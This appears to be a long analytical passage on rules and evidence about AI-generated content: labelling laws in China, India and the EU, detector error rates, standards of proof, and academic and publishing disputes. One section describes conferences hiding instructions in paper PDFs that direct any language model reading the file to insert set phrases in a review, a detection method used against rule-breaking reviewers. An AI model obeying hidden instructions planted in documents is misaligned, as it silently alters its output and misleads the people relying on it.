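The order of the grades is less convincing. A person who says he made a picture with an image generator usually knows better than anyone, yet his statement leads only to a "might be" notice. The drafters may have been thinking of people who disown a genuine but embarrassing video by declaring it artificial. "Suspected" is also very broad, because the article doesn't specify how strong the traces must be. A picture with a 30 per cent chance of being AI-made could carry the same notice as one with a 95 per cent chance.

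China's labeling rules don't require platforms to run detectors. Yu Yonghe, a bureau head at the country's internet regulator, explains in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* that many smaller sites lack the technical ability. The system therefore relies on metadata, users' declarations and any traces platforms identify, and it leaves watermarks optional. The compulsory check takes little effort and is rarely wrong, but it is easy to defeat. A screenshot loses the metadata, and if the uploader then says nothing, the content will probably get no notice. A platform that never looks for traces also has nothing to label, so it still benefits from not looking where the evidence is weakest.

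Yu counted more than 150 billion items labelled by major Chinese generators in the first four months, and more than 220 million to which the big social platforms had added notices. These numbers can't be used to work out how much AI content the platforms missed, because most chatbot output never reaches a social network. In a survey one month after the rules took effect, 76.4 per cent of respondents had noticed more labels and 60 per cent thought the labels worked as a warning. The standards committee that helped build the system ran the survey, and the published results don't show whether people understood the difference between "might be" and "suspected".

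### Asking the uploader and checking the answer

India's rules on labelling synthetic content took effect on 20 February 2026. Before a large platform publishes a user's post, it must obtain a declaration of whether the content is "synthetically generated", use reasonable technical measures to verify the answer, and add a prominent label if the declaration or the verification confirms that it is, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*. The duty applies to platforms with more than five million registered users, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

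The rules cover sound, pictures and video that look real and show a person or event. MeitY's October 2025 draft, *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), covered any "information" that reasonably appears authentic, which would have included the freelancer's article. Leaving out text was sensible because platforms would otherwise have had to verify millions of short comments. Detectors are least reliable on such comments, and most have no watermark.

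The ministry's (MeitY's) question-and-answer guide, *IT Act & Rules*, gives the example of a yes-or-no box whose answers the platform checks against metadata and "detection signals". A platform can't just collect the answers. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update IT Rules Amendment* (2026) stresses that the duty includes "reasonable and proportionate verification".

A detector's flags are less reliable when it checks only the uploads marked "no", because honest declarations have already removed many of the AI-made videos. Suppose one upload in twenty is an AI-made video of the kind the rules cover, and the platform's detector catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 3.8 per cent of genuine videos. If it scanned everything, about 53 per cent of its flags would be right. Now suppose that three in five people who upload AI videos declare them, so the platform can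 label those without a detector. Only about 2 per cent of the uploads marked "no" are then AI-made, and only about three in ten flags are right, so a platform that treated every flag as correct would wrongly contradict a truthful uploader about seven times in ten.

The word "confirms" allows a better practice. The platform could treat a flag as a reason to ask for the original recording, and label the video only if the reply or the file's metadata supports the suspicion.

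According to the ministry's guide, a platform fails in its due diligence if it "knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act upon" synthetic content that breaks the rules. Khaitan & Co's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* warns that the platform can then lose its safe harbour, the protection from liability for what users post. It isn't obvious whether "knowingly" also applies to "fails to act upon". A critic in Entrepreneur India's *India's New IT Rules Clamp Down On AI-Generated Content and Rampant Misuse* assumes that it doesn't, and expects platforms to verify everything they publish.

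On the narrower reading, a platform that scans, sees the flag and ignores it is still in the worst position, but one that refuses to scan breaches the separate duty to verify. The video platform therefore no longer benefits from staying ignorant, as it did under a rule about actual knowledge alone.

### The person who used the AI

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial, and to do the same for AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deployers are the most likely to know that the content came from an AI because they chose to use the system, so the duty to label it visibly doesn't depend on a detector.

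The European Commission's guidelines read "deepfake" widely. The Act speaks of content that resembles "existing" people, objects or events, and the guidelines include people who could plausibly exist. The shoe-shop owner who picked an artificial woman's hair and accent from a menu would therefore have to label her in the EU. The owner who left everything to a design agency probably wouldn't, because a company that merely commissions an advertisement, without deciding whether and how the agency uses AI, isn't a deployer. The agency is. In New York, by contrast, reading the agency's email is what gives the owner a duty. The EU's version also rewards a client who stays out of the decision, but somebody with full knowledge still owes the label. (When the European Commission (2026) approved the guidelines in July, it said that they would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language.)

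Broadcasters, platforms and others who only pass content on aren't deployers either. The guidelines "strongly" encourage them to keep existing marks and labels and to help people recognise AI content, but don't make them liable under the Act. Other laws may require more. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent markings among the measures that the very largest platforms can take against systemic risks, and it covers convincing fakes whether or not they were made with AI.

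Purely personal use is exempt as well, even if someone posts a deepfake on social media. The exemption ends when a person earns money from the activity regularly or acts in the course of a trade. If the EU's law had governed Christopher Kohls's mock Kamala Harris advertisement, he would probably have been a deployer, since he makes his living from such videos. He would have owed only the lighter disclosure for evident satire, which doesn't interfere with the humor. The rule's main gap is that it binds only the person who used the AI. Mary Franson, who shared the copy without the parody label, would therefore have owed nothing under Article 50(4), although her followers were the ones at risk of taking it for real.

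Suppose a chatbot wrote most of the freelancer's article about a town council's plan to close a library. Under the European rules, the article needs no label if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control, and if someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer has to engage with the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the grammar or glancing over the page before approving it isn't enough. The article loses the exemption if someone has an AI rewrite the text after the editor signs it off.

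So an editor who telephones the council, checks the closing date and confirms the quotations can publish without a label, whether or not she ever suspects a chatbot. An editor who runs the article through three detectors, gets three clean results and prints it unread hasn't reviewed it. In effect, the EU lets a publisher check whether a text is true instead of finding out who wrote it. This helps readers who want accurate news, but not those who care about AI authorship for its own sake. The exemption doesn't cover pictures, so an AI-made photograph of the library would need a label even if the editor had checked every fact in the caption.

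### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have long had a duty of this kind. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. The duty isn't specific to AI, so it covers an invented case whether a chatbot or a trainee made it up. Haber, in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, cites a database that had recorded 979 court cases involving AI-invented material by 1 March 2026.

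In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota's attorney general admitted that ChatGPT had invented citations in the deepfake expert's declaration, which his office had filed, and asked to submit it again with real references. The judge struck out the declaration. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented the other side, she held that the attorney general had a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to validate what his office filed. She also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results. If so, a lawyer who could easily have asked would not be excused by not knowing about the AI use.

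Failing to check a filing can also count against the party that receives it. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his writing and hadn't read the result before filing it. The court fined him $10,000. The other side asked for its legal fees but got none, because it hadn't told the court about the fake quotations and seemed to have noticed them only when the court raised the issue.

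The court refused to compensate an opponent who hadn't checked the citations, which is a gentler way to encourage checking than declaring a duty to check every one. There is a fair case for going no further. Opponents already have their own reasons to read the authorities cited against them, and if they shared the blame for missing a fake, the lawyer who filed it could use that as an excuse.

Haber argues that existing law overlooks individual professionals because the EU's AI Act is aimed at institutions and professional liability rules presume intentional misconduct. The first point is too broad, since the Commission considers a self-employed lawyer who uses ChatGPT for work a deployer. The Act's labelling duty still doesn't cover the lawyer's briefs, because they aren't published to inform the public. The second point doesn't fit *Kohls* or *Noland*, where carelessness was enough. Haber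 is more persuasive about what happens after a mistake, when other people cite the invented source and it begins to look established.

Citations are also unusually easy to check. Looking up the 23 quotations in *Noland* at five minutes each would have taken less than two hours and given a nearly certain answer. No detector lets an editor check a photograph's origin with anything like that certainty, so a strict duty that works well for lawyers doesn't transfer directly to questions of AI origin.

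### What a check is worth

A rough calculation shows when a less reliable check is worth requiring. Suppose that 2 per cent of the pictures and videos offered to a publisher are undisclosed deepfakes, that publishing one does $5,000 of harm, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 3.8 per cent of genuine items. The 3.8 per cent is Originality.ai's rate on human prose in Epoch AI's test, used here because nobody has measured the rate well for pictures as publishers receive them. The other numbers are invented.

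If p is the share of deepfakes, r the detection rate, H the harm, f the false-positive rate and F the cost of one false alarm, the average gain from checking an item is

prH − (1 − p)fF.

Out of 1,000 items, 20 are deepfakes and the detector catches 16, which prevents $80,000 of harm, or $80 per item checked. It also flags about 37 of the 980 genuine items. The cost of those mistakes depends on what the publisher does with flagged items.

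| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Harm prevented per item | Cost of false alarms per item | Net result per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the sender for the original file | $50 | $80 | $2 | $78 gained |
| Reject the item and stop working with the sender | $5,000 | $80 | $186 | $106 lost |

Both rows use the same detector. Asking the sender about the 16 actual deepfakes as well adds 80 cents per item. Even if asking exposes only half of them, the check still prevents $40 of harm for less than $3.

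With these error rates, asking is worthwhile as long as more than about one item in 2,100 is a deepfake, while rejecting is worthwhile only if the share is above 4.5 per cent. The decision also depends on how much harm a fake would do. If a fake picture of a village flower show would do $40 of harm, the detector prevents only 64 cents of harm per item, so even asking costs more than it saves.

A much better detector would change the second row. With a false-positive rate below about 1.6 per cent, the gains from rejecting flagged items would exceed the losses on average. At the 0.03 per cent that the best text detectors reach on clean English prose, false alarms would cost only about $1.50 per item. But the publisher and the public get the $80, while the loss falls on a few honest photographers who never agreed to bear it. The publisher also needs to know the detector's error rate for the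 kind of material it is checking, and for pictures it usually doesn't.

A duty to look is therefore much easier to defend than a duty to act on a detector's score. A mediocre detector and rough estimates can justify looking, but compulsory action needs a detector whose false alarms are rare and well measured.

### Booksellers and the limits on a duty to inspect

The most serious objection to these duties is that people who must inspect what they distribute will distribute less. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller under an ordinance that punished shops for stocking obscene books even if the owner didn't know what was in them. Justice Brennan reasoned that a bookseller who could be jailed for the contents of a book he hadn't read would sell only books he had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books as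 well as obscene ones.

A law that punished a news-stand or website for every unlabelled AI picture, regardless of what it knew, would have much the same effect. It might be worse, because a bookseller can find out what is in a book by reading it, but a platform's employee can watch a realistic street interview ten times and still not know whether an AI made it.

The Court hasn't ruled out every duty to inquire. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) it upheld the conviction of a luncheonette owner who had sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old. New York's law covered sellers who had grounds to look further into the magazines' contents or the buyer's age. It also excused sellers who made an honest mistake about age after a reasonable attempt to find out. The Court relied partly on the state courts' view that a seller had to be aware, in some manner, of the kind of material he was selling.

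The age check is a good model. It takes little effort, usually gives a clear answer, and protects the seller even if the boy's identity card is a convincing forgery. Reading a file's metadata or asking a supplier is a similar step. A duty to establish where every video came from would put publishers closer to the bookseller's position. American courts might still reject a narrow duty if it singled out political speech, which was one reason California's election deepfake law was struck down.

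Complaints from India suggest that platforms under pressure may block ordinary posts. The human-rights group WITNESS (2025) objected that the draft rules would chill speech and harm independent journalists and small creators. Jha (2026), in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*, describes a petition about a related rule, which requires large platforms to use automated tools to find and remove copies of content that the authorities have already restricted. The opposition party's youth wing alleges that Meta blocked ordinary posts between late September and late November 2026, including birthday wishes and a wedding invitation to the opposition leader, Rahul Gandhi. According to the petition, the posts had only his name or photograph in common.

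These are one side's allegations. If they are true, even a duty to match identical copies, one of the easiest tasks for software, led a platform to remove far more than the law required. A duty to recognise AI content would make it much easier to remove too much. India's rules also protect platforms that remove material to comply with them, so removing too much is safer for platforms than removing too little.

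The best reply is that a platform should have met its duty once it has read the metadata, asked the uploader and shown the right notice, even if the video later turns out to be fake. It then has no reason to delete doubtful videos. Some people will still object that a "suspected" notice on a true recording of police violence is itself an injury, and they have a point, because the notice can be wrong in seven cases out of ten and still look official. The platform should at least give its reason, such as "no origin record and inconsistent shadows", so that viewers can judge.

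### Privacy, small users and the reward for ignorance

Checking can also mean handing over other people's material. An editor who pastes an unpublished article into a commercial detector sends it to a company the writer didn't choose, and a messaging service required to check pictures would have to inspect its users' private ones. China's system also makes content easier to trace. Platforms write their name or code and a reference number into the files they label, and a generator that gives a user output without a visible label must keep the logs for at least six months. Investigators could use these records to identify an anonymous satirist as easily as a fraudster.

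Most of the intrusion from checking is avoidable. Software can read a file's metadata on the editor's own computer, and a record of the date and result is enough to prove that she checked. The duty can reasonably exclude private messages, since reading everyone's messages does more harm than one deepfake in a family group usually does.

The burden of checking is the easiest objection to answer, because it grows with the number of items and matters less when they are important. If a proper check takes two minutes, an ordinary person who shares 20 posts a day would spend about 243 hours a year checking, or six working weeks. Hardly anyone would comply, and a law that nearly everyone breaks invites selective prosecution. India's five-million-user threshold and the EU's exemption for personal use both avoid this problem. But a threshold based only on size can miss a small account whose single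 post reaches millions, so reach is the better test.

Supporters of a duty to look object that rules like New York's can reward an advertiser for never asking his agency how it made the picture. Under a duty to ask, the advertiser would be in breach for not asking.

A duty to check doesn't completely remove the reward for not knowing, because a company can check badly on purpose. If the rule requires only "appropriate technical measures", the company can buy a detector that rarely flags anything. The remedy is for the rule to name specific steps. A requirement to read the metadata, ask the supplier and keep the answer is much harder to follow insincerely than a requirement to use a tool, and if the supplier lies, the blame shifts to the supplier.

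### What each party could reasonably be asked to do

An advertiser has the least excuse for not knowing whether a picture came from AI, because he ordered it. Before publishing, he could ask the agency in writing whether AI made or altered any person shown, and keep the reply. If he doesn't ask, the law could treat him as knowing what a truthful reply would have told him. This is close to constructive knowledge, but it replaces the argument about what a reasonable advertiser does with a fixed requirement to ask. He doesn't need an AI detector, because a supplier's answer is better evidence than a detector's score and takes little effort to get.

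Publishers handle other people's work, so they need to ask more questions. The magazine could ask every contributor a specific question based on its own rule, such as whether a chatbot wrote the first version of any passage. It could check the metadata of each photograph, and require the original file whenever a picture shows an identifiable person doing something that would ruin them. It should check the facts in every article regardless of who or what wrote it. Running a detector on text is optional, and if the detector flags a piece, that is a reason to ask the contributor for drafts.

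The editor could then phone the freelancer about the photograph on the evening of her deadline. If he doesn't answer, she can run the article with another picture. She could replace the photograph in a subscription advertisement just as easily. But if the picture showed a mayoral candidate taking cash and the election were the next day, holding it back would be a real loss to voters, and a rule should let her decide whether to publish it, provided that she tried to check.

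A platform's basic duty should be to read existing marks, keep them attached, ask uploaders whether they used AI, and show a notice that matches the evidence. Closer inspection makes sense only for content that many people see. Suppose one in a thousand of a platform's million monthly uploads reaches 100,000 viewers, and a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each of those, asking for the original recording and looking for earlier copies. That takes about 333 hours a month, roughly two full-time jobs. At the error rates in the calculation above, a detector would flag about 53,000 of the million uploads. Spending 20 minutes on each would take about a hundred people, who would mostly be reviewing videos that hardly anyone watches. Waiting until a video reaches 100,000 views would still miss fakes that spread before the review, so reviews should start well below that threshold during an election or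 a riot.

Ordinary sharers shouldn't have to investigate anything, but they can reasonably be expected not to crop out a label, and to delete or correct a post once someone shows them that it is fake. China's rules forbid any organisation or individual to remove or forge the labels "maliciously". That qualifier matters because it is wrong to cut "PARODY" out of a video to fool people, but not to take a screenshot on a phone that drops the metadata.

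## Proof before accusing someone of using AI

If an AI detector flags an article that a freelancer wrote himself, the harm to him depends on what the editor does next. He loses half an hour finding his notes if she asks how he worked, but he loses the fee if she cancels the commission. The same evidence can therefore be strong enough to justify asking him but too weak to justify canceling.

### How sure a decision-maker has to be

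Let p be the probability that the person used AI, W the harm of penalising someone innocent, and L the harm of letting off someone guilty. The expected harm is (1 − p)W from penalising the person and pL from letting them off. Penalising therefore does less harm on average than letting the person off only when p is greater than W / (W + L). Courts' standards of proof roughly fit this pattern.

| Standard | Usual rough probability | Harm of a wrong penalty compared with a wrong acquittal |
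|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | Over 50% | Equal |
| Clear and convincing evidence | About 75% | 3 times as bad |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90–95% or more | 9 to 19 times as bad |

Civil courts mostly use the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. American courts require clear and convincing evidence for some more serious civil matters, such as ending a parent's rights over a child, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges usually refuse to attach percentages to these phrases, so any figures are only a guide. Even a high probability may not be enough if it comes only from statistics about a group, as with the gatecrashers at the stadium.

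### Ten thousand essays

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector, and AI wrote 1,000 of them. The detector catches 90 per cent of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 900 AI-written essays and 90 human ones, so a flag is right 91 per cent of the time. This is well above the rough figure for clear and convincing evidence, but a university that punished everyone flagged would punish 90 students who did their own work.

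If AI had written only 1 per cent of the essays, the detector would correctly flag 90 AI essays and wrongly flag 99 human ones, so a flag would not prove AI use even on the balance of probabilities. Two students could therefore hand in the same essay and get the same detector score, but only the one whose classmates cheat more would be found guilty. A student could fairly object to that. The university could respond by assuming a low base rate for everyone, but it would then need stronger evidence about the essay.

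A second piece of evidence can supply this. The table shows what happens to the 990 flagged essays if the university acts only when the second piece of evidence also points to AI. The second detector has the same error rates as the first. The last row assumes, for illustration, that four in five students who used AI and one in five honest students can't show convincing drafts.

| Second piece of evidence | AI essays still under suspicion | Human essays still under suspicion | Chance that the suspicion is right |
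|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| A detector that makes independent errors | 810 | 1 | 99.9% |
| A detector that repeats half of the false flags | 810 | 45 | 95% |
| A detector that repeats all of the false flags | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| No convincing drafts | 720 | 18 | 98% |

A second detector adds nothing if it repeats the first one's false flags. In the 2023 TOEFL study, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays, probably because they reacted to the same plain style. Several essays by one student may also all be flagged because of her style. Missing drafts are a different kind of evidence, because a student's style doesn't affect whether her word processor kept old versions.

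Asking for drafts clears 72 of the 90 honest students, but it also clears 180 who used AI. Students can fake drafts, which would weaken the check over time.

### Discipline at Adelphi, Minnesota and Yale

Universities have begun to defend findings of AI use in court. In November 2024 Micah Oelze, a professor at Adelphi University in New York, reported a first-year student, Orion Newby, for using AI on an essay that Turnitin had given an AI score of 100 per cent. Newby, who is autistic and had help from a university tutor, denied it. According to Oelze, he admitted only to using Grammarly, a writing assistant. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI writing at 0 per cent.

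The university sent Newby to a plagiarism workshop and notified him that Oelze had found him responsible. Oelze then emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and advised him to object again. Oelze and the office each seem to have relied on the other to judge the evidence. Newby appealed, but the officer who had issued the notice rejected the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient.

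In January 2026, the New York Supreme Court, a state trial court, annulled the finding against Newby and ordered Adelphi to clear his record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026). Justice Marber held that Oelze's email undermined the charge. Adelphi's code required a "preponderance" of the relevant information, but the officer hadn't considered the two contrary results. Newby also had no adviser of his choice, and the same officer had decided both the case and the appeal.

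CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* wrongly reported that the court had found that Newby did not use AI. A court reviewing a private university's discipline decides only whether the university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules. The parents' detector results may have been weak evidence, since poor detectors miss a lot of AI text, but Adelphi couldn't know which way the evidence pointed overall without considering them.

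The University of Minnesota won a harder case without relying on a detector. It expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, over an August 2024 exam that allowed class materials but not AI. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that a hearing panel unanimously found that he had more likely than not used AI. The panel accepted that the graders could recognise AI writing, and cited irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony.

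The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld Yang's expulsion in February 2026. It asked whether substantial evidence supported the finding, which is a lower bar than whether the finding was correct. A federal court had already dismissed a separate suit. According to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, that court said Yang had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence, and an appeal.

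The irrelevant sources and inconsistent testimony are useful evidence because they don't depend on style. The graders' impression is weaker evidence. Isley and colleagues found that admissions officers agreed only moderately with a detector, though graders who know the subject may do better. One faculty member also put the exam questions to an AI program and saw similarities to Yang's answers. But honest answers to the same question also resemble each other, so the comparison means little unless Yang's answers were closer to the program's than other students' answers were.

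The panel's standard of proof is harder to defend than its finding. By the formula above, expelling a student on the balance of probabilities implies that wrongly ending a doctoral career is no worse than wrongly keeping a cheat, which hardly anyone believes. A standard of clear and convincing evidence would suit expulsion better, and the panel might have found that Minnesota's evidence met it.

Yale's case shows how a demand for corroboration can go wrong. A teaching assistant flagged one of 72 exams in an executive MBA course in spring 2024, partly because it was unusually long. According to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026), a professor then relied on four things:

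- The detector GPTZero rated several answers as likely AI-written.
- One answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's answer to the same question.
- The student, Thierry Rignol, did relatively badly on the question where AI helped least.
- The teaching team doubted that anyone could write so much polished text in four hours, but didn't test this.

The GPTZero result and the overlap are nearly the same evidence, because both measure how much the answers resemble a model's prose. Rignol, who is French, argued that detectors misjudge non-native English speakers. If his style explained the flag, it might also explain some of the overlap. It wouldn't explain the weak answer, but every student does worst on some question.

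Yale repeatedly asked Rignol for the Word file behind his PDF. He did not explain until the November hearing that he had used Apple's Pages instead. He sent the Pages file within an hour and offered to bring in his laptop the next week. That evening the Honor Committee found him liable for "not being forthcoming" and suspended him for a year. It later decided he had also broken the exam's rules and gave him an F.

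A judge in the lawsuit has asked why a cooperative person wouldn't simply have mentioned Pages. But a university should penalize poor cooperation only if it made a clear request, and asking Rignol which program he had used would have settled the confusion in August. Otherwise a university that can't prove AI use can punish the accused for how he answered the accusation. Rignol also alleges, in a complaint published by Mealey's, that a dean and the committee's chair pressed him to confess falsely. If that is true, a confession would have been weak evidence that he had used AI.

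No court has decided whether he used AI. In May 2025 a judge refused to reinstate him during the lawsuit because reinstatement would neither exonerate him nor repair his reputation, according to Law360's *Judge Won’t Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case* (2025). Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension* reports that he also lost the right to sue anonymously, so the lawsuit has made the accusation public.

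### Two novels

Publishers have no hearings and no fixed standard of proof. Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026, weeks before its American release. Readers had complained about the prose for months. A test with Pangram, an AI detector, suggested that 78 per cent of the text was AI-made, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. But according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026), Hachette acted only after The New York Times brought it evidence. A Hachette spokeswoman described a "lengthy investigation".

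Ballard told the Times that she hadn't used AI herself, but that an editor she hired for the original self-published edition had. Even a perfect detector couldn't test that claim, because it can show that an AI produced the words but not who asked for them. Who used the AI matters a great deal to Ballard, who wrote in a statement quoted by Futurism that "my name is ruined" over something she didn't personally do, but it matters less to a publisher that only wants to sell human writing. Hachette could have withdrawn the book on the evidence about the text, but to call her a liar, it would have needed evidence about her, such as her correspondence with the editor.

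Before making an accusation, an accuser should also check that the text given to the detector matches the published one. A blogger found that Pangram's report on *Shy Girl* relied on a copy from a site known for pirated books, though that copy may have been identical to the published novel.

Jerry Falade's case involved more money and less public evidence. Minotaur Books had bought two of his novels for over $2 million in an auction with 13 other publishers. According to KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026), an editor elsewhere raised concerns about AI during the submission process, and Falade's agent, Marc Gerald, said Falade then gave conflicting answers. Falade says he is "Definitely innocent!!!".

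Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) reports that an author's agents withdrew the first book because they could no longer "authenticate" how the manuscript had evolved. They didn't claim to have proved AI use, but in effect they put the burden on him to show how he wrote the book.

That is more reasonable for a new contract than for a punishment. No author is entitled to a $2 million deal, a buyer may ask where an expensive purchase came from, and a novelist knows better than anyone how he wrote his novel. But the withdrawal let the whole publishing trade know that he was suspected, which does much of the same harm as a finding of guilt. Publishers could reduce that risk by telling authors at the outset which drafts to keep and by settling doubts before announcing a deal.

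### Hidden phrases in conference papers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) obtained much better evidence in 2026 by planting it. Some of its reviewers worked under a policy that banned language models entirely, and the others under one that allowed them for tasks such as polishing a review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers caught 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban and then used a model. These reviewers had used one in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total.

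Some of the offending reviewers were reciprocal reviewers, authors who review other papers in return for having their own considered. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to 398 such reviewers, about 2 per cent of all submissions. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

The organisers made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a person reading the page, that told any language model given the file to include both phrases in its review. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction over 80 per cent of the time.

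A match is strong evidence because a human reviewer is very unlikely to include both phrases by chance. If a human review contains 20 of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that both of the organisers' random picks are among them is (20/170,000)², or about one in 72 million. Over 10,000 such reviews, the chance of even one false flag is about one in 7,000. ICML puts the chance at one in 10,000 for all the reviews under the ban. A style detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 100 of 10,000 human reviews, and one with a rate of 0.03 per cent would flag about three.

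Rao, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) that the random draw also protects people whose own style resembles a language model's, whom a style test would flag repeatedly. A watermark's green lists protect them in the same way.

ICML added other safeguards. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban, and ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* says ICML told each reviewer which policy applied. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warned that reviewers who broke the policy could lose their own submissions. A person inspected every match, in case a reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it. The organisers used no general AI detectors and did not judge anyone's intentions. Some of the reviewers who were caught wrote in to accept responsibility.

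The evidence supported the charge, because the rule banned any use of a model and the phrases showed that a model had helped write the review. The penalty is easier to criticise, because rejecting a paper also punishes its other authors, who may not have known how their colleague wrote a review.

NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers in 2026, but the case for its version is weaker. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the phrases NeurIPS used included "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer might well write. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. ICML's error bound depends on choosing phrases at random, so it wouldn't apply if NeurIPS used the same phrases for every paper. The organisers won't discuss the details, so outsiders can't tell how much weight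 they give to a match.

The hidden text also misled an honest reviewer. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, saw it after converting a PDF to Word, assumed that the authors had planted it to get a good review, and at first rejected their paper. He objects that setting traps on the assumption of bad faith damages the trust that reviewing needs. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers who were tired of pasted AI reviews. Both may be right, since the support may come from people the trap didn't catch. The trap also works less well once everyone knows about it, and ICML admits that it probably caught only the most careless.

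A teacher could hide an instruction in an essay question in the same way, but a blind student's screen reader might read it aloud, and she might follow it as part of the assignment. A check on students would have to allow for that.

Sometimes an accuser doesn't need to prove AI use. The machine-learning conference ICLR forbids false claims and fabricated data whether or not the author used a language model. An invented reference breaks such a rule even if a person made it up.

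### Genuine recordings dismissed as fakes

People can also falsely claim that something real was made by AI. As fakes become more common, wrongdoers can more easily dismiss true recordings as fake, an advantage legal scholars call the "liar's dividend." In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally at Detroit's airport, although journalists had filmed the event from many angles.

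Suppose the magazine editor's photograph of a mayoral candidate taking an envelope of cash is genuine, and the candidate says that an AI made it. His denial is almost worthless as evidence, because a guilty candidate would probably deny it too. If 5 per cent of such pictures are fake, everyone in a fake picture denies it, and 80 per cent of people in genuine ones do too, his denial raises the chance of a fake only from 5 to about 6 per cent. Proof that he was in another city that day would be much stronger evidence.

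The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question. It makes sense to put it first on the person who wants others to rely on a picture. American federal courts roughly follow this rule, since someone who offers a recording must produce enough evidence, such as testimony from a witness who was there, for a jury to find that it is what they claim. An editor should likewise be able to name the photographer, or have the original file, before she prints a picture.

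Once the editor has done that, the candidate should have to give a specific reason for doubt, such as the alibi or an inconsistency in the file. Otherwise anyone could reopen the question about any recording just by claiming it was AI. But he shouldn't have to prove that the picture is fake, because that may be impossible if she has the file and he has only the printed page. If he gives a good reason, the editor should let an independent expert examine the original. If she refuses, readers can fairly hold that against her.

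Under the same rule, a teacher who accuses a student has to prove the accusation, even though the student has any drafts. The student may have to answer a clear request for them, and an unexplained refusal can count as evidence. But if she never kept drafts and wasn't warned that she should, her failure to produce them is not an admission that she used AI.

### Whether a strong detector could be enough

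The case for relying on the best detectors is stronger than most universities' warnings suggest. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them with a false-positive rate of 0.03 per cent, the upper limit for Pangram 4.1 on clean English documents. It would correctly flag 900 essays and wrongly flag about three, so a flag would be right 99.7 per cent of the time, which is better evidence than many disciplinary panels get from witnesses.

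Banning detectors also doesn't stop people from suspecting AI use. In a study by Isley and colleagues, admissions officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected of using AI, and applicants can't contest a suspicion that nobody has recorded. Students who do their own work also lose out when classmates get better marks for work a chatbot did.

The false-flag rate of 0.03 per cent comes from documents known to be untouched by any chatbot. Many students use AI to correct their grammar, which some courses allow, and a panel can't tell from a flag whether the student broke that course's rule. Even at that rate, if 20,000 students each submit ten essays a year and write nine in ten of them without AI, there would be 54 false flags a year, perhaps mostly against the same few people.

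The university's response to a flag should therefore depend on how much the student could lose. A flag from a strong detector is reason enough to ask for drafts and talk through the essay with her. It might also justify requiring a supervised rewrite, which takes an honest student an afternoon and lets her show she can do the work. A failing grade should require evidence that doesn't depend on her style, such as her inability to explain her own argument. Before expelling anyone, a panel should have clear and convincing evidence from more than one source. It should also let the student see the detector's name, version and measured error rates, because she can't challenge a number without knowing how it was produced.
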